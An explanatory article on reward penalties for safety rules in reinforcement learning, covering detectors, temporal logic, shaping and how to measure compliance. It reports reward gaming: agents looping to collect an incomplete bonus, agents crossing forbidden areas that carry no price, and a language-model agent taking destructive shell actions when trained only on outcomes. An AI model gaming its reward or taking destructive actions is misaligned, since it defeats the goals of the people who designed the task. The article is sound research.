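# Reward penalties for safety specifications in reinforcement learning: effects on compliance and performance

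## Background: rewards, rules and agents that learn together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, the reward, that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Engineers have applied the method to games, robots, driving, power grids and, more recently, language models that use software tools. In most of these settings, people want more than a finished task. A delivery robot should also keep away from pedestrians, and a software agent should not delete a database while fixing a bug. A common way to teach such rules is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks one. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty, on how well a program can recognise a broken rule and, where several agents learn at once, on how they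 behave towards each other.

### The learning loop

A warehouse robot might learn in simulation to carry parcels from a shelf to a packing table. At every time step, it reads the state of the warehouse (its own position and the positions of the parcels) and picks an action, such as moving to the next square. The simulation then works out the new state and returns a reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), where MARL is short for multi-agent reinforcement learning, specifies the agent by a policy, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action, and a learning algorithm, which uses the rewards to update the policy. The policy often starts random. An episode is one run of the task, from the starting state to the delivery or a time limit. Training can take thousands of episodes, which is one reason so much of it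 happens in simulation.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less.

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for putting a parcel on the table, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else. With γ = 0.95, a route of ten moves has a return of 0.95⁹, about 0.63, and a route of fourteen moves has a return of 0.95¹³, about 0.51. Discounting makes the shorter route worth more, even though the reward for the parcel is the same.

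### Why an unpriced rule gets broken

Now suppose that the ten-move route crosses a walkway meant for people. The designer included no term for the walkway in the reward, which is the only signal that training uses. The shortcut is therefore still worth 0.63 and the detour 0.51, so a robot that learns well will cross the walkway.

An agent can also fail to learn a rule when breaking it brings no advantage. If two actions lead to the same return, training favors neither, and the agent may settle on either.

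The problem comes partly from how people usually build simulations. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks for robots that handle household objects typically define success as reaching the goal, whatever the robot damages on the way. They warn that a robot trained on such a measure may look successful in simulation while relying on behaviour that would be unsafe or destructive in a real home. The robot did less damage when they trained it with damage-aware reinforcement learning, which makes damage part of what the robot learns from.

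Language-model agents show the same pattern. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Breaking these rules did not affect whether a task counted as solved. Models rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent types real shell commands, a small model trained only on outcomes took 3.71 destructive actions per episode, against 0.66 for a model that also received a penalty for each one. Both models solved only about one in ten tasks, so the comparison is good evidence about the penalty's effect on harm but weak evidence about its effect on a capable agent's performance. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that reward can reinforce breaking a rule even when the agent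 has been told the rule.

### The basic formula

The remedy is to give each rule a price. For m requirements, the reward that the learning algorithm receives at each step becomes

training reward = task reward − (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ)

Agents receive the task reward for doing the job. Each v is the output of a violation detector, a program that checks the state or history of the simulation and returns 1 (or a graded amount) if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. Each w is a penalty weight, which converts a violation into units of reward. The product wv is the penalty term for one requirement, and a complete choice of terms and weights is a reward scheme. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression with "costs" in place of detected violations.

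In the warehouse example, the detector fires when the robot steps onto the walkway, on the fifth move of the short route. The penalty enters the return as 0.95⁴ × w, or about 0.81w, so the shortcut's return is 0.63 − 0.81w. This is higher than the detour's return until w reaches roughly 0.14. Below that weight, the robot's best policy is still to cross the walkway, exactly as it would be with no penalty, and above it the best policy is to take the detour. The switch is abrupt in this example, but real tasks have many routes and noisy learning, which make it less sharp.

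### Specifications, compliance and performance

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020), a study of agent teams trained in a simulated factory, defines a system's specification as the full set of requirements on it. Functional requirements concern what the system must achieve, such as delivering every parcel or finishing all orders. Non-functional requirements concern how it may do so, for instance without collisions or needless wear on the machines. The system should break soft requirements as little as possible and must never break hard ones, such as stopping when the emergency signal sounds.

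The formula handles hard and soft requirements in the same way, multiplying a weight by the detected violation. A designer who wants a requirement never to be violated can only give it a larger weight.

A reward scheme should be judged on both compliance and task performance. Compliance is how rarely, or how mildly, the trained agents violate the specification, and task performance is how well they do the task. Ritz and colleagues counted violations over all agents and all steps of an episode, and measured performance as the number of steps until every agent had finished. The training reward is not a substitute for either measurement. If a designer doubles a penalty weight and the warehouse robot behaves exactly as before, each violation lowers its total reward by twice as much, even though its compliance and performance are unchanged.

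Reporting compliance alone would be just as misleading, because an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every repetition of the experiment, a failure they call the inaction trap.

### Several agents in one environment

A warehouse with one robot can be modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. With several robots it becomes a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. The agents act simultaneously, and their combined choice, called the joint action, determines the next state and the rewards. Each agent usually sees only part of the state. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, reaching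 10ᴺ for N agents with ten possible actions each.

Rewards in a Markov game can be individual, so that each robot is rewarded for its own deliveries and penalized for its own violations, or common, so that the whole team receives the same reward. A common reward suits a common goal, but it doesn't show which agent's actions produced it. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that collect resources for a shared reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it, and in the same step agent B picks up another one. The team's reward is positive, so training makes A more likely to walk away from resources. Penalties cause a similar problem. When one robot steps onto the walkway, a robot that followed the rules receives the same deduction, so training discourages whatever the second robot was doing.

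Agents that learn together disturb each other's learning, even when each has its own reward. Suppose two robots share a narrow aisle, and robot B, early in training, always backs out when it meets another robot. Robot A can then enter the aisle safely and receives no collision penalties there. Later B learns that backing out wastes time and stops doing it. The same action by A in the same state now leads to a crash. From A's side the environment has changed, although the building has not, and A's old experience is out of date. This is called non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It complicates penalty design because how often an action incurs a penalty, and therefore how strongly training discourages it, depends on what the other agents are doing at that stage of training.

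### The learning algorithms

Value-based methods estimate, for each state s and action a, the return that follows from taking that action and acting well afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value. After each step, Q-learning corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, and r is the training reward, including penalties. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. A penalty therefore lowers the value of the action that triggered it. Over many updates, the γ term also lowers the value of the moves that led up to that action. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. In independent DQN, each agent trains its own network and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*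 that independent Q-learning can perform well but may fail to converge, for the reason just given.

Two other value-based methods use a simulator's full information during training, but each agent acts only on its own observations afterwards. Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate the value of a joint action as the sum of one value per agent and fit that sum to the common reward. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own network.

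QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network, which can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways. The one restriction is that raising any agent's value must never lower the team's, so the best action for each agent is also, by the network's estimate, the best for the team. Amato also expects this to fail when the right choice for one agent depends on what another does in the same step. An example is two robots at a doorway, one of which has to wait. Many safety rules are about situations like this.

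Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower it for those that turned out worse. A second network, the critic, often supplies the expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by moving an action's probability away from its old value, which keeps training stable. Its multi-agent form, MAPPO, trains the agents with a critic that uses information from all of them, while each agent still acts on its own observations. For language models, many developers drop the critic and instead have the model attempt the same task several times, then compare each attempt with the group's average.

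Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO are older methods that are still in use. *Coordination Matters* (2026) compared all four in its evaluation of cooperative learning.

### Blocking, constraints and prices

Instead of penalizing violations, a designer can put a filter, or shield, between the agent and the environment to check each proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a shield that changes the action by the smallest amount that keeps the predicted next state within bounds. It produced no violations during training on the tasks its inventors tried. However, a shield needs advance knowledge, such as a model of what each action will lead to, and it does not teach cooperation. Ritz and colleagues argue that if several robots want to leave through one exit, blocking single moves might prevent collisions but would give the robots no incentive to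 learn to take turns, so they could end up in a deadlock. Another approach is constrained training, where the designer sets a limit on violations and the algorithm searches for the highest return within it, often by adjusting the penalty weights (then called Lagrange multipliers) during training. The limit usually applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode can still exceed it.

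A fixed penalty gives a weaker guarantee than either. Kushwaha and colleagues state that a weighted sum of reward and costs "does not guarantee constraint satisfaction". The agent has to commit violations to learn how they are penalised, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real warehouse floor. The forbidden action also remains available after training and only incurs a penalty. With a walkway penalty of 0.2, above the threshold of 0.14, the robot's best route is the detour. If the company then retrains it with a reward of 2 for urgent parcels, the shortcut is worth about 1.10 and the detour 1.03, so the best route for those parcels crosses the walkway again.

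## Writing a requirement as a penalty term

The walkway rule was easy to turn into a penalty because the simulation's state already includes the robot's position. "Never run a red light" takes more work. The designer has to decide which events break the rule, write a violation detector for those events, and choose how its output enters the reward. A careless choice at any of these steps leaves some violations unpenalised.

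### From a sentence to a detector

Consider a simulated delivery car at a junction. The designer starts by naming the facts that matter, each of them true or false at every time step: the light is red, the car is behind the stop line, the car is in the junction. The obvious detector returns 1 whenever the car is in the junction and the light is red. But a car that entered on green may still be in the junction when the light changes, and it has broken no rule. A better detector compares two consecutive steps:

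v = 1 if the car was behind the line one step ago, the light was red at that moment, and the car is past the line now; otherwise v = 0

A detector that reads only the state, and not the agent's action, can report false violations or miss real ones. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with traffic rules. If the rule is to stop at a red light, the state "at a red light" does not show whether the car is braking, so the detector treats every arrival at a red light as a violation. If the rule forbids drinking while driving, the detector reads only the state "driving" and misses the violation, because drinking is an action. To fix this, Neufeld et al. add lists of mandatory and prohibited actions for such states.

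Some detectors are short formulas. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars. The detector fires when the tip of the arm is horizontally inside a pillar and at a height between the pillar's base and top. The simulated pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass through one and still reach the goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside.

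The red-light detector above does not cover a car that avoids the light by cutting across a petrol station. The designer has to decide whether that breaks the rule. If it does, it needs a separate detector.

### Five ways to charge for the same drive

Suppose the car's drive lasts twelve one-second steps, and it crosses two junctions on red. It is in the first junction during steps 3 and 4, at full speed, and in the second during steps 8 to 11, at half speed. The table compares five forms of penalty, with every weight set to 1 and no discounting. "Severity" is the car's speed as a fraction of the speed limit.

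| Form of penalty | Added by first junction | Added by second junction | Whole drive | What it leaves unpriced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each violating step | 2 | 4 | 6 | Speed |
| Each violating step, multiplied by severity | 2 | 2 | 4 | Standing still in the junction |
| Each entry on red | 1 | 1 | 2 | Everything after the entry |
| Once per episode | 1 | 0 | 1 | Every later violation |
| Every step from the first breach to the end | 10 | 0 | 10 | Every later violation |

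The totals matter little, since the designer can rescale any weight. Rescaling cannot change how the charge divides between the two junctions.

With a penalty for each violating step, the slow crossing is penalized twice as much as the fast one, so an agent that will run the light anyway does better to accelerate. This form suits rules where longer violations do more harm, such as a rule against standing on a walkway.

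Multiplying the penalty by speed removes that incentive, because driving at half the speed for twice as long incurs the same total penalty. But a car that halts in the middle of the junction has a speed of zero, so it incurs no penalty for blocking it. A graded penalty is also small for mild violations, so the designer has to check that even the mildest one loses more reward than it gains. Thresholds make this problem worse. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a model of simulated traffic in which a hard threshold gave no safety label to vehicles with more than 5 metres of clearance and more than 6 seconds to a possible collision. Most vehicles met both conditions, and steering the model towards safer driving then had no effect distinguishable from zero.

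If the penalty applies only once per episode, an agent that has run one red light gets no further penalty for running a second. The same is true of a language-model agent that receives one penalty for a whole attempt, however many rules it broke. A penalty that repeats at every step after the first breach also adds nothing for later breaches, and its total depends on when the first one occurs. A breach at step 3 brings a total penalty of 10, while the same breach at step 12 would bring a penalty of 1. This repeating penalty also gives the agent a reason to end the episode quickly by any means available, including a crash if crashes carry no penalty of their own.

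A designer can combine forms of penalty, such as a large one each time the agent enters the junction on red and a small one for each second it spends there.

Another option is to end the episode at the first violation, so that the agent loses any later reward. Two groups tried this and abandoned it. In preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, the arm trained without the study's extra safety term reached a 100% collision rate. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that ending episodes early prevented their simulated drones from learning the task unless a safety filter also corrected the drones' actions. This is likely because an untrained agent breaks the rule almost immediately and so experiences little of the task.

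### Rules that depend on the past

To penalize every second that a car spends in the junction after entering on red, the detector has to store the color of the light when the car entered. Two cars may be in the same place under the same light even though one entered on green and the other on red. If the agent's state does not include this difference, Q-learning assigns both situations the same value, an average that is wrong for both. The usual solution is to copy the detector's memory into the agent's state, which takes one extra bit here. The reward then depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so ordinary learning algorithms apply again.

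Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. Its most common version, linear temporal logic, adds words about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on, "eventually p" means that it holds at some step, and "p until q" means that p holds at every step before q first becomes true. The red-light rule becomes "always, if the light is red, the car does not cross the line". Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them as events occur. The automaton serves as the detector, and its current state is the memory that the agent needs.

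*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of duty by their timing. Some apply at a single moment, some require a condition to hold until a deadline, and some require an event to happen before a deadline. The timing affects when a penalty can arrive. If a car must keep its lights on until sunrise, the penalty can arrive as soon as they go off. If it must reach the market before sunset, the penalty can arrive only at sunset, although the car may have lost the time hours earlier. The learning algorithm then has to propagate the penalty back through all the steps in between.

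When there are several agents, a rule may apply to the team as a whole. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) adds operators that count agents and order their actions, for rules such as "no more than two robots may work on this object at once" or "a guard robot must inspect the area before another robot enters". Ordinary temporal logic can express both rules, but a single automaton for the whole team's specification grows exponentially with the number of agents. Using a separate detector for each requirement avoids building that automaton, but the agents then need access to the memory of every detector that affects their rewards.

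### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic extends these rules to measured quantities and time limits. It also defines a robustness score, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the rule and negative if the behaviour breaks it, and whose size is the margin. For the rule "stay at least 1 metre from people", the score at each step is the distance in metres minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" takes the highest. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

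Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from the nearest person, and its distances over five steps are 3, 1.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2 metres. The margins are 2, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2 and 1, so the score for the requirement is the smallest margin, −0.4.

Using such a score directly as a severity penalty causes several problems. The score is not fully known until the episode ends. The first two steps of the example establish only that the final score will be at most 0.4. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore uses an interval that must contain the final score. The score also depends on the whole history. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, note that earlier methods handled this by adding past states to the agent's current state, which becomes unworkable for rules that span a long time. They instead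 translate the formula into an automaton with a clock and give the agent the automaton's internal state and clock readings.

The score also reflects little of what happens after the first breach. At step 4 the robot is still too close to the person, but the score remains at −0.4, as it would if the robot had kept its distance from then on. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) reward the agent at each step for the change in its score. They point out that this signal disappears once a safety rule is broken, because no later action can repair the breach. They add a separate penalty at each step, the severity charge from the table, which is proportional to the depth of the violation at that moment. In the example, these penalties would total 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, times a weight.

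Rules joined by "and" hide progress in a similar way. If a robot is 0.4 metres too close and 0.1 metres per second too fast, slowing down does not change the combined score, which is the lower of the two rules' scores. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a term that rewards progress on each part. Units also matter, because measuring speed in centimetres per second would make the excess speed the larger violation.

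Finally, a high average score can hide frequent violations. A policy that scores +5 in half of its episodes and −1 in the other half averages +2, while a policy that never breaks the rule but always scores +1 averages only +1. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues train for the probability of satisfying the rule and use the average score only as an additional measure. They prove that a policy that reaches the maximum total reward of 1 in their scheme satisfies the rule with probability 1.

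### Monitors that withhold all further reward

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) generates the whole reward from formulas. Its reward monitors read each new state and return a reward, either for full satisfaction of a formula or for the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it. Once the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor holds the reward at a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode, overriding the rewards for every other formula. This is meant to prevent a car that has run a red light from making up for it by driving well afterwards.

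This differs from a penalty that continues to apply, because the agent also loses its task reward, so the loss from a violation rises with the value of the task. In the warehouse example, a fixed penalty of 0.2 no longer deterred the shortcut when the reward for urgent parcels rose from 1 to 2. If stepping onto the walkway cancelled the reward for the parcel, the shortcut would earn nothing in either case.

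Still, if the method's fixed value is zero, a violation after the agent has collected its last reward does not lower its return. After any violation, all actions earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to finish the task, avoid a second violation or limit the damage.

The experiments leave unclear how well the method works as a safety measure. Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with hand-written rewards on standard test environments, including three small grid worlds designed for safety research. With the monitors that grade satisfaction, average task completion was 77% in one grid world, against 97% with the hand-written reward. It was 29% against 61% in another, and 53% against 50% in the third. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of holding the reward fixed after a breach.

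### Exceptions, and duties that follow a breach

Laws and social norms often contain exceptions, and many prescribe what to do after a violation. In their 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues trained a merchant in a small grid game to gather wood and ore and sell them at a market. They modified an earlier method that rewarded the agent for each step in which its behaviour satisfied a rule. A rule that begins with "if" is satisfied whenever its condition is not met, so the merchant could collect this reward without doing anything useful, and it got stuck in cycles.

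In one worked example, taking wood from trees is banned and the discount factor is 0.9. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if the reward for complying exceeds about 103 points per step. It travels on to the market instead of lingering only if that reward stays below about 60, so no value satisfies both conditions. If the designer instead deducts points for each violation, the minimum is still 103, but there is no maximum because lingering earns nothing.

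An exception can then be written as a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got 100 back if it had none yet, and it learned to take wood exactly once. The detector for the exception must fire only when the detector for the ban does, or the agent would gain 100 points with no penalty to cancel.

A duty that applies only after another rule is broken needs its own penalty. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when bandits attacked it there. It had to pass through one such area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second area that it could have entered to collect more resources. It could not have learned this from a single formula requiring both rules to hold, because the unavoidable first breach would already have made the formula false.

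The result also depended on resetting the detector. An automaton that has found a violation normally stays in its final state, which here would mean a penalty at every later step, as in the last row of the table. Neufeld and colleagues reset it after each violation. They write that without the reset, the merchant would not have avoided the second area, because it would have been penalized whether or not it entered. These demonstrations used one small game, with penalty sizes found by trial and error, so they show that the technique can work but not how often it does.

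### Charging for a filter's corrections

Where a safety filter checks the agent's actions, the designer can penalise the corrections instead of the violations. If the agent proposes action a and the filter replaces it with a′, the reward becomes

training reward = task reward − α‖a − a′‖²

Here α is the penalty weight and ‖a − a′‖ is the size of the filter's correction. The penalty is applied before any harm occurs and grows with how unsafe the proposed action was. It needs no separate violation detector, but it is only as accurate as the filter.

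Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. One group of agents trained with the filter, the correction penalty and safe starting positions. Another trained without any of these and received a constant penalty for each violating step. In the final test, with the filter on, the best correction penalty gave a return of 214 out of 250 and the best constant penalty gave 210, a small difference compared with the spread of about 14 in each group. During training, the filtered agents violated the limits in 0.22% of steps, compared with 67% for the other group, though most of that gap is due to the filter.

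The filter also has to stay in place. When the researchers removed it for the test, all the agents violated the limits, and the best filtered agent's return fell from 214 to 31. With a correction penalty ten times as large, the return held at 211, but violations still occurred.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers also add reward terms to speed up learning, for instance by rewarding each step towards the goal. This is reward shaping. In its best-understood form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

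F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these terms almost entirely cancel. For three steps, with discounting, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel in what is called a telescoping sum. If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the episode starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

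Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that no other kind of added term has the same guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. The basic theorem assumes a fixed potential, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

The theorem implies that if the best policy violates a requirement, adding a shaping term will not make it compliant. Suppose the warehouse designer tries to protect the walkway by giving it a potential of −1 and every other square a potential of 0. With γ = 0.95, the shaping term gives the robot −0.95 for stepping onto the walkway and +1 for stepping off it. The second reward comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95. The two cancel, and the best policy still crosses the walkway. A shaping term can help an agent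 find the best policy sooner, including a compliant one if the existing penalties already make compliance optimal. But a penalty meant to make an optimal violation suboptimal has to change the ranking of policies, so it cannot be a shaping term.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward has the same telescoping form, with the robustness score as its potential. However, they do not set the potential to zero at the end, so the final score stays in the return and the agent learns to raise it.

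Shaping can increase violations during training. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid with a line of lava and a single gap. When they based the potential on the shortest safe path to the goal, the agents learned faster than without shaping. When they used straight-line distance, the agents learned no faster, and 53% of episodes early in training ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

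The cause is the rule that final states have a potential of zero. All other squares had negative potentials, and falling into lava ends the episode, so stepping into the lava gave the agent a bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The bonuses even out over a whole episode, but an untrained agent has not yet learned what it loses by dying. Lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava did not help. The agent died in 56% of early episodes and learned no faster.

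### When a term covers only half of the behaviour

In the same experiments, agents exploited an incomplete term. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained another 20 agents with a bonus for every move closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, so an agent could step back and earn the bonus again. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares for ever was worth about 2 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

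None of the 20 agents learned the task, and after training they moved in loops in almost every episode. When the same distance measure was used in potential form, which subtracts as much reward for moving away as it adds for moving closer, 17 of 20 learned it. The original term was a bonus, but agents can exploit a penalty in the same way if its detector misses some violations. If the red-light detector misses cars that cut through the petrol station, training will favor that route whenever it yields more reward than any other way past the light.

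Anyone looking only at the safety figures would have missed the problem. On the lava grid, only 8% of the looping agents' early episodes ended in death, the lowest rate of any group with the same field of view.

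## Measuring compliance and performance in simulation

A designer should choose measures of both compliance and task performance before training starts, to catch failures like the looping agents. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to report only the measures that happened to improve.

### Why the training reward is a poor measure

Suppose four warehouse robots earn 1 for each parcel they deliver and lose 0.5 for each collision. With one policy, the team delivers 20 parcels per episode and has 2 collisions. With another, it delivers 28 parcels and has 18 collisions. Ignoring discounting, the penalised returns are

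20 − 0.5 × 2 = 19 and 28 − 0.5 × 18 = 19

The second policy causes nine times as many collisions, but the two penalised returns are equal. The ranking depends on the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the first policy has the higher return, 18 to 10, and at a weight of 0.25 the second does, 23.5 to 19.5. An experiment that compares penalty weights therefore can't use the penalised return as its measure.

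Published results often include such mixed scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, trained teams of agents in simulated worlds with obstacles and plotted a score that adds the task cost to the safety penalty. In their navigation tasks, the task cost at each step is the distance to the target. Each step of contact with an obstacle adds a penalty of 10, as much as ten steps spent one unit further from the target. They also report a violation rate, the share of 100 test episodes in which any agent incurred a penalty.

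Task reward can be hard to interpret even after the penalty is removed from the score. In *CAPSULE* (2026), one comparison method earned more reward on a simulated hopping robot because it ignored the safety constraints. The task reward may also include shaping terms, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks. Direct measures such as parcels delivered, steps needed or the share of episodes completed are easier to interpret.

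### What each measure hides

The table shows invented results for four policies, each tested for 100 episodes. The robots complete an episode if they deliver every parcel before the time limit.

| Policy | Collisions per episode | Episodes with a collision | Fastest collision | Episodes completed | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 100% | 0.1 m/s | 100% | 0% |
| B | 2.0 | 5% | 2.0 m/s | 95% | 95% |
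| C | 0.3 | 30% | 0.5 m/s | 70% | 40% |
| D | 0.3 | 30% | 0.5 m/s | 70% | 70% |

Over 100 episodes, policies A and B have the same average number of collisions. With A, the robots brush against each other twice in every episode. With B, they have five pile-ups of 40 collisions each and no other collisions. The average is a reasonable measure if the requirement is soft and concerns scratched paintwork. If the requirement is hard, a single collision violates it, so the share of episodes with any collision is more informative.

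Constrained training usually limits average violations across episodes, so policy B would meet a limit of two collisions per episode despite its pile-ups. *SteinGate* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of individual episodes in the last 20% of training that stay within the limit.

The severity of violations should be measured separately. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both the largest violation and the total amount by which the agent exceeded its limits. The largest violation captures a single hard crash, and the total captures a mild breach that lasts a long time.

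Policies C and D differ only in the last column. All of C's collisions happened in episodes the robots completed, and all of D's happened in episodes they failed to complete. If a team completes a share s of its episodes and has no violation in a share c, its safe completion rate can be anywhere from s + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of s and c. Here the range is 40% to 70%. The designer therefore has to count safe completions episode by episode, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) does under the name "safe success rate".

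An agent that does nothing scores zero on safe completion, so this measure exposes agents that avoid penalties by not acting. However, it doesn't distinguish a scratch from a serious crash, or a quick delivery from a slow one.

*SteinGate* also measures the average return over compliant episodes only. An agent that complies only when the route happens to be clear could score well on this measure, so readers also need to know how many episodes were compliant.

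### During training and afterwards

Violations during training matter even in a simulator, because they show whether compliance is stable. *CSPO* (2026) ignores the first 30% of training, then measures how often the average violation cost exceeds its limit and how long the cost takes to fall back below that limit. A policy that alternates between compliance and violation may look safe if training stops while it is compliant.

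Algorithms need a separate test after training because their results can differ from those recorded during training. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) tested eight learning algorithms on simulated industrial planning problems and flagged any result that differed by more than 100 points and more than 30% between the end of training and the later test. In a maintenance-scheduling problem, two algorithms had violation costs that differed by more than both thresholds between training and the test.

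### Comparing teams of different sizes

Suppose each robot has a 5% chance of stepping onto the walkway once during an episode, independently of the others. A team of four averages 0.2 violations per episode, and at least one robot breaks the rule in 18.5% of episodes (1 − 0.95⁴). A team of eight averages 0.4 violations, with at least one in 33.7% of episodes. Individual robots are equally compliant in both teams, averaging 0.05 violations each per episode.

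Collision counts should be divided by the number of pairs of robots, because each collision involves two robots. A team of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four robots and 28 for eight. If every pair collides as often as before, going from four robots to eight makes the total 4.7 times as large and more than doubles the number per robot, while the number per pair stays the same.

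Episode length also affects the violation count, since a larger team may finish sooner and have less time to break rules. The designer can divide the count by the number of steps, or by the number of opportunities to break a rule, such as the times a robot came within reach of the walkway.

Ritz and colleagues' total for the factory can rise with team size even if every agent behaves as before, but the raw total is still worth reporting because people in a real factory would be exposed to it.

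### Controls

The first control is a run with every penalty weight set to zero and violations still recorded. Without it, a designer who sees violations in 2% of episodes can't tell whether the penalty helped, because unpenalised agents might break the rule just as rarely. *SafeDiSTL* includes such a run, using MAPPO with only the task reward, and gives every method the same number of simulation steps.

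The designer also needs evidence that the task can be done without violations. Kushwaha and colleagues state that the theory of constrained training normally assumes this. If the assumption is false, no penalty weight can produce safe completion. A hand-written controller that completes the task without violations is sufficient evidence.

Most of the problems that Ramanujam and colleagues studied involve no chance, so they could use standard optimisation software to find the best possible reward with every constraint enforced. In one problem, the agent schedules five power generators for a day, and the reward is minus the operating cost. The best possible reward is −197,258. Two algorithms had no violation cost in the test, so they would have looked equally good if only compliance had been reported. But one scored −220,312 and the other −556,101, an operating cost nearly three times the optimum.

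A simple rule can also be a useful baseline. In an inventory problem with a best possible reward of 11,266, the highest-scoring learned policy earned 7,599, while a rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949.

Researchers have to repeat training because the starting network and the agent's exploration are random. Each run uses a different seed, a number that fixes the random choices. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten seeds, selects one saved policy from each run using ten episodes, and then tests that policy on 1,000 more. The 10,000 test episodes come from only ten trained policies, so the paper calculates its 95% intervals across the ten runs.

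The paper also reports the interquartile mean, which can hide a bad run because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Suppose nine runs never violate the rule and the tenth does so in half of its episodes. The share of safe episodes is 95% overall, but its interquartile mean across runs is 100%. The paper therefore does well to give the worst run's safety rate too.

A policy that never breaks a rule in testing may still break it too rarely to show up in that number of episodes. A policy that breaks a rule in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent episodes without a violation. With 1,000 episodes, a policy that breaks the rule in 0.3% of them has the same chance.

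Those episodes should contain situations that the agents did not encounter in training, such as new starting positions or obstacle layouts. The designer should test every reward scheme on the same situations, so that none gets an easier test. *SafeDiSTL* uses 128 shared starting situations in its navigation task. If the designer uses the test results to choose a penalty weight, the final test needs a new set of situations.

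### SafeOR-Gym and the breakdown by requirement

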